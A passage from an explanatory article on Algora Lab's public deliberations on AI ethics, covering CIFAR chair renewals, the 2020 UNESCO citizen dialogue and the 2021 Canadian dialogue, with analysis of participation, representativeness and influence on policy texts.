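- February 2024: Sandusky (2024), in *CIFAR welcomes five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, named three renewals, all from the first group of chairs in 2018.
- September 2024: CIFAR's *2024 a year of renewal growth* (2024) counts 21 renewals in February and September together. That leaves 18 for September, and their names are hard to find.
- April 2025: CIFAR's *Strengthening Canada’s AI talent ecosystem* (2025) has two renewals at Mila, neither of them Dilhac.
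- July 2025: Brooks (2025), in *New and returning AI talent at CIFAR*, listed renewals only at the Vector Institute.
- October 2025: CIFAR's *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025) has eight renewals at Mila. Four are people who received their chairs alongside Dilhac in 2019, but he is not there.
- December 2025: Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, named three at Mila, without Dilhac.
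- May 2026: Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, named five at Mila, again without Dilhac.

Dilhac is unlikely to be one of the 18 from September 2024. At least 16 of the 34 people in the December 2019 group appear in the later announcements, and their renewals all date from April 2025 or later. If CIFAR had renewed Dilhac's chair, it would probably have done so around the same time.

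A renewal since then also looks doubtful. The Logic reported that the May 2026 awards used up the programme's remaining money while the federal government was preparing a new AI strategy.

The chair may have been the lab's only regular source of money, so the chair's end would help explain why there is so little record of the lab's activity since 2024. Obvia is more secure because the Fonds de recherche du Québec renewed its mandate for five years in 2023. Dilhac and former members of the lab could therefore continue their work on deliberation there without using the name Algora Lab.

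## What happened when the lab helped run public deliberations for UNESCO and Canada?

Algora Lab helped run two large public deliberations. In the summer of 2020, people from 54 countries discussed UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics. In the spring of 2021, people in Canada discussed how their country should handle AI. Both deliberations took place online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and most participants in each were university graduates.

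### The UNESCO dialogue

In November 2019 UNESCO's member states asked for a recommendation on AI ethics, a set of standards for governments to apply. A group of experts wrote the first text in about six weeks. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May, has values, principles and 11 policy actions. UNESCO then consulted people in three ways:

- An online survey drew more than 800 responses.
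- Regional meetings, which UNESCO organised with host countries and institutions, had more than 500 participants.
- The deliberation workshops, which Mila and Algora Lab coordinated, had about 500 participants by UNESCO's count.

These figures come from UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the revised text of 7 September. UNESCO had hoped to consult more than 50,000 people, according to Mila. The three strands reached roughly 1,800 people, who together made more than 50,000 comments.

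The lab's team could not lead discussions on five continents itself, so it recruited local facilitators through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks. It trained each one individually in six skills, from the basics of AI to running a workshop. Facilitators also received a sheet on each theme and guides to moderating and taking notes. Two team members were available to help with questions, logistics and posters.

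The facilitators helped find participants, led the discussion and wrote a summary. Noiseau and colleagues argue that this made the sessions more welcoming, because facilitators spoke the participants' language and understood their customs. It also meant that a participant's remark reached UNESCO's experts only if both the facilitator's summary and the team's included it.

Each discussion covered one of seven themes, such as education, the environment or access to data. It started from an illustrated story about AI in everyday life. Participants then put three tests to the draft recommendations on that theme:

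- Sufficiency: does the recommendation answer the main ethical questions in the story?
- Relevance: does it fit the case?
- Applicability: could people put it into practice in a particular place?

In the lab's guide, a hospital turns away a courier named Hakim because of an app's risk score. His story can illustrate the tests. The May version asked states to ensure that "harms caused to users through AI systems" could be investigated, punished and redressed. This request is relevant because the app's score kept Hakim from being treated. It may not be sufficient, because a lawyer could argue that the hospital was the user. It is applicable only where an authority can investigate a hospital's software. The September draft called for stronger enforcement but kept the word "users".

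### How many people deliberated?

The usual total of 611 participants combines two kinds of session.

| | Full workshops | Shorter sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Number held | 37 | 11 |
| Participants | 287 | 324 |
| Average group | About 8 | About 29 |
| Length | 2 hours 45 minutes | About 2 hours |

The team called the shorter sessions "délibinaires", a cross between a deliberation and a webinar. They were a practical way to reach more people through partner organisations, but Noiseau and colleagues say the format left less time for argument and did not fully allow participants to reconsider their views or reach a joint decision. By the lab's definitions, these sessions were closer to consultation. They accounted for 53% of the participants, while 287 people took part in a full deliberation.

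The organisers held 48 sessions, fewer than the 60 or so they had planned, but they passed their target of 500 participants. Participants came from 54 countries, compared with the planned 25, but this is less impressive than it looks because one online session could bring together people from several countries.

UNESCO's figure of about 500 is also lower than the team's. UNESCO may have rounded down to be cautious or repeated the number in the plan. The difference matters little because neither figure separates the two kinds of session.

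### Who took part in the UNESCO dialogue?

Women made up 49% of participants and men 51%. The group was much less balanced by education, as 73% had a university degree. Of those who answered a survey afterwards, 65% were aged 18 to 34, none were between 65 and 74, and 41% said they belonged to a marginalised group. Participants needed an internet connection and a device to take part.

Recruitment probably explains much of this. Facilitators and partners invited people they could reach, who often resembled them. For example, Sustainability in the Digital Age's *UNESCO is requesting a citizen deliberation on AI* (2020) invited Canadians to a session on a Tuesday afternoon in July. Most people who saw the notice and were free for two and a half hours probably already knew something about the subject.

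Noiseau and colleagues reply that they were looking for arguments on which people converged, not a representative sample of the world's population. They report several positions that emerged regardless of culture. But this agreement was clearest in countries with several workshops, where participants had similar education, social class and knowledge of AI. Graduates in one country may agree because of their shared education, and the workshops could not rule that out.

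### The charge of tokenism

The sharpest criticism came from a separate session for Indigenous participants from several countries, who described UNESCO's consultation as tokenistic. Some thought UNESCO had already decided the agenda and the results. The participants also objected that their session came near the end of the process, and they asked UNESCO to involve Indigenous peoples properly and from the start.

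Noiseau and colleagues date this session to 11 August 2019, which must be a mistake. UNESCO did not set up its expert group until March 2020, so there was no draft to discuss in August 2019. The right date is probably 11 August 2020, one day after the date Algora Lab gives for the end of the workshops.

The team accepted part of the criticism. It knew of no earlier UNESCO consultation on AI specifically with Indigenous peoples, and it agreed that the discussion had to fit a text written without them. It says it tried to make room in its report for views that were very critical of the recommendation. It also blamed the timetable, because participants probably knew the report was due within weeks, which may have added to their sense that nobody would take much notice. With more time, the team would have organised more separate workshops.

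This answer is candid, but its last part doesn't address what the participants were asking for, which the lab calls co-construction. UNESCO had commissioned comments on a finished draft, and more workshops in August would still have come after the experts had chosen the values, principles and policy areas.

### Did the workshops change UNESCO's text?

Noiseau and colleagues write that the dialogue "actively contributed" to the second version of the recommendation, and they highlight five points that the workshops emphasized. Comparing the May version with the September draft gives some support to four of them.

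| Emphasis | May 2020 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal power between countries | Asks states to prevent AI monopolies and to help poorer countries join international discussions | Adds that advanced countries owe the least advanced solidarity, and that large technology companies can more easily exploit poorer countries |
| Local context | Asks developers to respect local customs, and lets countries make rules suited to their cultures | Drops the line on countries' own rules, but asks that policies reflect each state's circumstances and promises help in assessing its readiness |
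| An intersectional approach to discrimination | Lists racial, ethnic, gender, age and cultural bias | Has longer lists and a chapter on gender, but little on how forms of discrimination combine |
| Information and communication | Discusses journalism and disinformation, but has no policy action devoted to them | Adds measures on disinformation, hate speech, access to information and support for the media |
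| Emotions and relationships | Asks for research on people's long-term interaction with AI | Adds patients' ties to family and staff, pupils' ties to teachers, and the effect of robots on human relationships |

The intersectional emphasis is the weakest. Intersectionality means that someone can face discrimination that no single category captures, as when a system works well for white women and Black men but badly for Black women. A longer list of categories does not address this. The fifth emphasis is the most persuasive because the additions are specific and the May version had almost nothing like them.

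Even so, a match does not prove that the workshops influenced the draft. The experts also had the survey responses and regional meetings to draw on, and participants in either could easily have raised disinformation or the power of technology companies. The team was due to deliver its report at the end of August, only about a week before the date on the revised draft, although the experts may have seen results earlier. The workshops probably reinforced changes that others were also asking for. Showing that they caused a particular change would require the experts' working notes.

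The September draft adds Indigenous communities to environmental projects and to the monitoring of AI policy, and adds Indigenous languages and knowledge to the chapter on culture. But the May version had also listed the groups that AI governance should invite to take part, with Indigenous communities first, and the September draft replaced that list with the word "inclusive".

Governments then revised the text. According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), 48 member states and two observers sent comments, many with proposed wording, and UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working through them. In May, Noiseau and colleagues did not yet know whether the citizens' views would remain in the text. Member states adopted the final version, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 23 November 2021. So many people had changed the text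 by then that the September draft is a better place to look for the workshops' influence.

The Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI makes the stronger claim that the participants' input and the experts' work "resulted in" the adopted Recommendation. This omits the other two strands of the consultation and the 48 governments.

### The Canadian dialogue

The Canadian dialogue ran from 30 March to 13 May 2021, with 19 online workshops and 437 participants. Thirteen workshops were for the general public, and 288 of the 750 people who registered took part. The other six were for 149 secondary-school students, whose teachers signed up whole classes. Most of the youth sessions took place in Montréal, and three were at one girls' school.

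The organisers gave participants more freedom than UNESCO had allowed, with no draft to mark up. Trained university students facilitated and took notes while groups of six to ten read a story and agreed on three ethical issues. The facilitator then explained the regulatory tools available in Canada, and participants proposed measures. Each group chose three of the measures for their relevance, feasibility and effectiveness.

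Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published 23 of the stories, in eight fields from health to "predictive justice". Five are versions of stories in the lab's 2020 guide, including the ones about Elias and the insurer and about Sofia and the cubic Earth. The guide's only other story, about Hakim, is not among the 23.

### Should Javier stay in prison?

One of the justice stories begins in September 2023, soon after Javier, 21, receives a five-year prison sentence for attempted murder. A year later, the parole board reviews the case with a program called CONTA, which compares Javier with similar prisoners, estimates the risk of another crime, and gives the board three options. The factors it considers include age at first offence, family relationships, education, work, and alcohol and drug use.

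| Option | More time in prison | Follow-up after release | Risk of reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | None | 20% |
| 2 | 3 years | 1 year | 25% |
| 3 | 1 year | 3 years | 20% |

Based on their experience, the board members would prefer to release Javier with two years of follow-up. They are free to do so, but CONTA has not suggested it. Instead, they choose the first option, which costs less than the third for the same risk, and Javier serves his full sentence.

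A group could find at least four problems here. Nobody can easily explain why the first and third options carry the same risk. Some of the factors are beyond Javier's control. Whether Javier spends three more years in prison depends on cost savings. And the board gives up its own judgment, although the law lets it decide. The group would have to choose three of these problems and then propose remedies, perhaps a duty to explain each risk score, or a rule that the board must record its own view before it sees the program's output.

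### What Canadians said

Participants worried most about the use of AI in policing and justice. All nine discussions on this theme called for strict control of AI for mass surveillance and for predicting crime. Participants insisted that people should make the decisions, and some suggested a complete ban. They also feared that staff would follow a system's advice even when they disagreed with it.

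That last fear is reasonable, but it is also unsurprising, because the stories had presented it to participants. Javier's parole board defers to the software, as do the immigration official, the child-protection worker, the police officers and the head teacher in other stories.

Other responses depended less on the script. Some participants said that the system in their story did nothing about the causes of crime, and that crisis teams, therapy and prevention should come before better policing. These participants questioned whether anyone should build the system, which partly answers the worry that discussing a working system leads only to small adjustments.

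Bias and discrimination were a main concern in every field, and privacy and transparency in nearly all. Students who discussed a medical chip in the arm worried about unequal access between rich and poor parts of the world, and about what would happen if blood tests showed cannabis use. Adults wanted schools to teach the basics of AI from the primary years, with help for rural and disadvantaged communities.

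Participants were still fairly hopeful about AI. In a survey after the public workshops, 74% agreed that AI's social benefits were significant, and 71% that people could trust AI if public authorities regulated it. Only 42% thought the benefits outweighed the harms, while 41% had no opinion. Some participants disliked the questions because their answers depended on the AI system and the rules governing it, and because the survey seemed to imply that society should adopt AI.

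The organisers asked the same six questions before and after the discussion, but the federal report gives only the later answers. Comparing the two surveys could have shown whether the discussions changed people's minds.

### Who was missing in Canada?

Among adults who gave demographic details, 91% had a university degree, and only one person had neither a degree nor a college diploma. Only 128 people completed the demographic survey, so the true share of graduates may differ, but the replies would have to be very skewed for the full group to be representative.

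The organisers had tried to avoid this by inviting more than 350 community organisations, advertising on social media and putting the lab's guide online so that nobody would feel unqualified. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada concluded that the guide failed to attract people without a university education or an existing interest in AI.

Other barriers were more practical. Participants had to give up about three hours, have a good connection and speak English or French. People who joined by telephone could not answer the surveys. The federal report describes a Scottish consultation that paid individuals £20 and offered technical help but reached only 49 people.

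The organisers held no workshops specifically for Indigenous people. They had sought advice from community leaders and tried to arrange some, but lacked time, money and existing relationships with communities. They decided to make Indigenous participation central to a second phase, which they expected in 2023. Waiting was arguably better than holding a hurried session for the sake of appearances. But less than a year earlier, Indigenous participants had told the lab's team that they wanted to be involved from the start, and the first Canadian recommendations again came before their input.

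### From the workshops to the government

The working group drew on the workshops and on a separate online survey of 1,222 adults. It made eight recommendations to the federal government:

- Fund a national network to share materials for discussing AI, with a toolkit for communities.
- Add questions about AI to regular national surveys.
- Support a free online course on AI.
- Hold more public dialogues, above all on policing.
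- Run a long-term public information campaign.
- Pay for ten years of work to make public engagement more inclusive.
- Make high-speed internet affordable everywhere.
- Promote public engagement and Canada's approach to responsible AI abroad.

Almost all of these recommendations concern what the public knows about AI and how the government communicates with the public, and none would restrict a particular use of AI. Participants' clearest demand was for strict control of AI in policing, but the working group recommended only that people be consulted before policy is made on it. This is because the group's mandate was limited to public awareness. Its report refers readers to a separate account of the workshops for views on regulation. Participants who argued for a ban might still feel that they were only offered more consultation.

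The working group planned to focus next on Indigenous and other under-represented communities. The federal report came out too early to record what the government did with the other proposals. It would be easy to check whether the government adopted some of them, such as the course or the new survey questions, which the group wanted in the 2022 Canadian Internet Use Survey. Progress on internet access would be weak evidence of the dialogue's influence, because the government already planned to connect 98% of Canadians by 2026.
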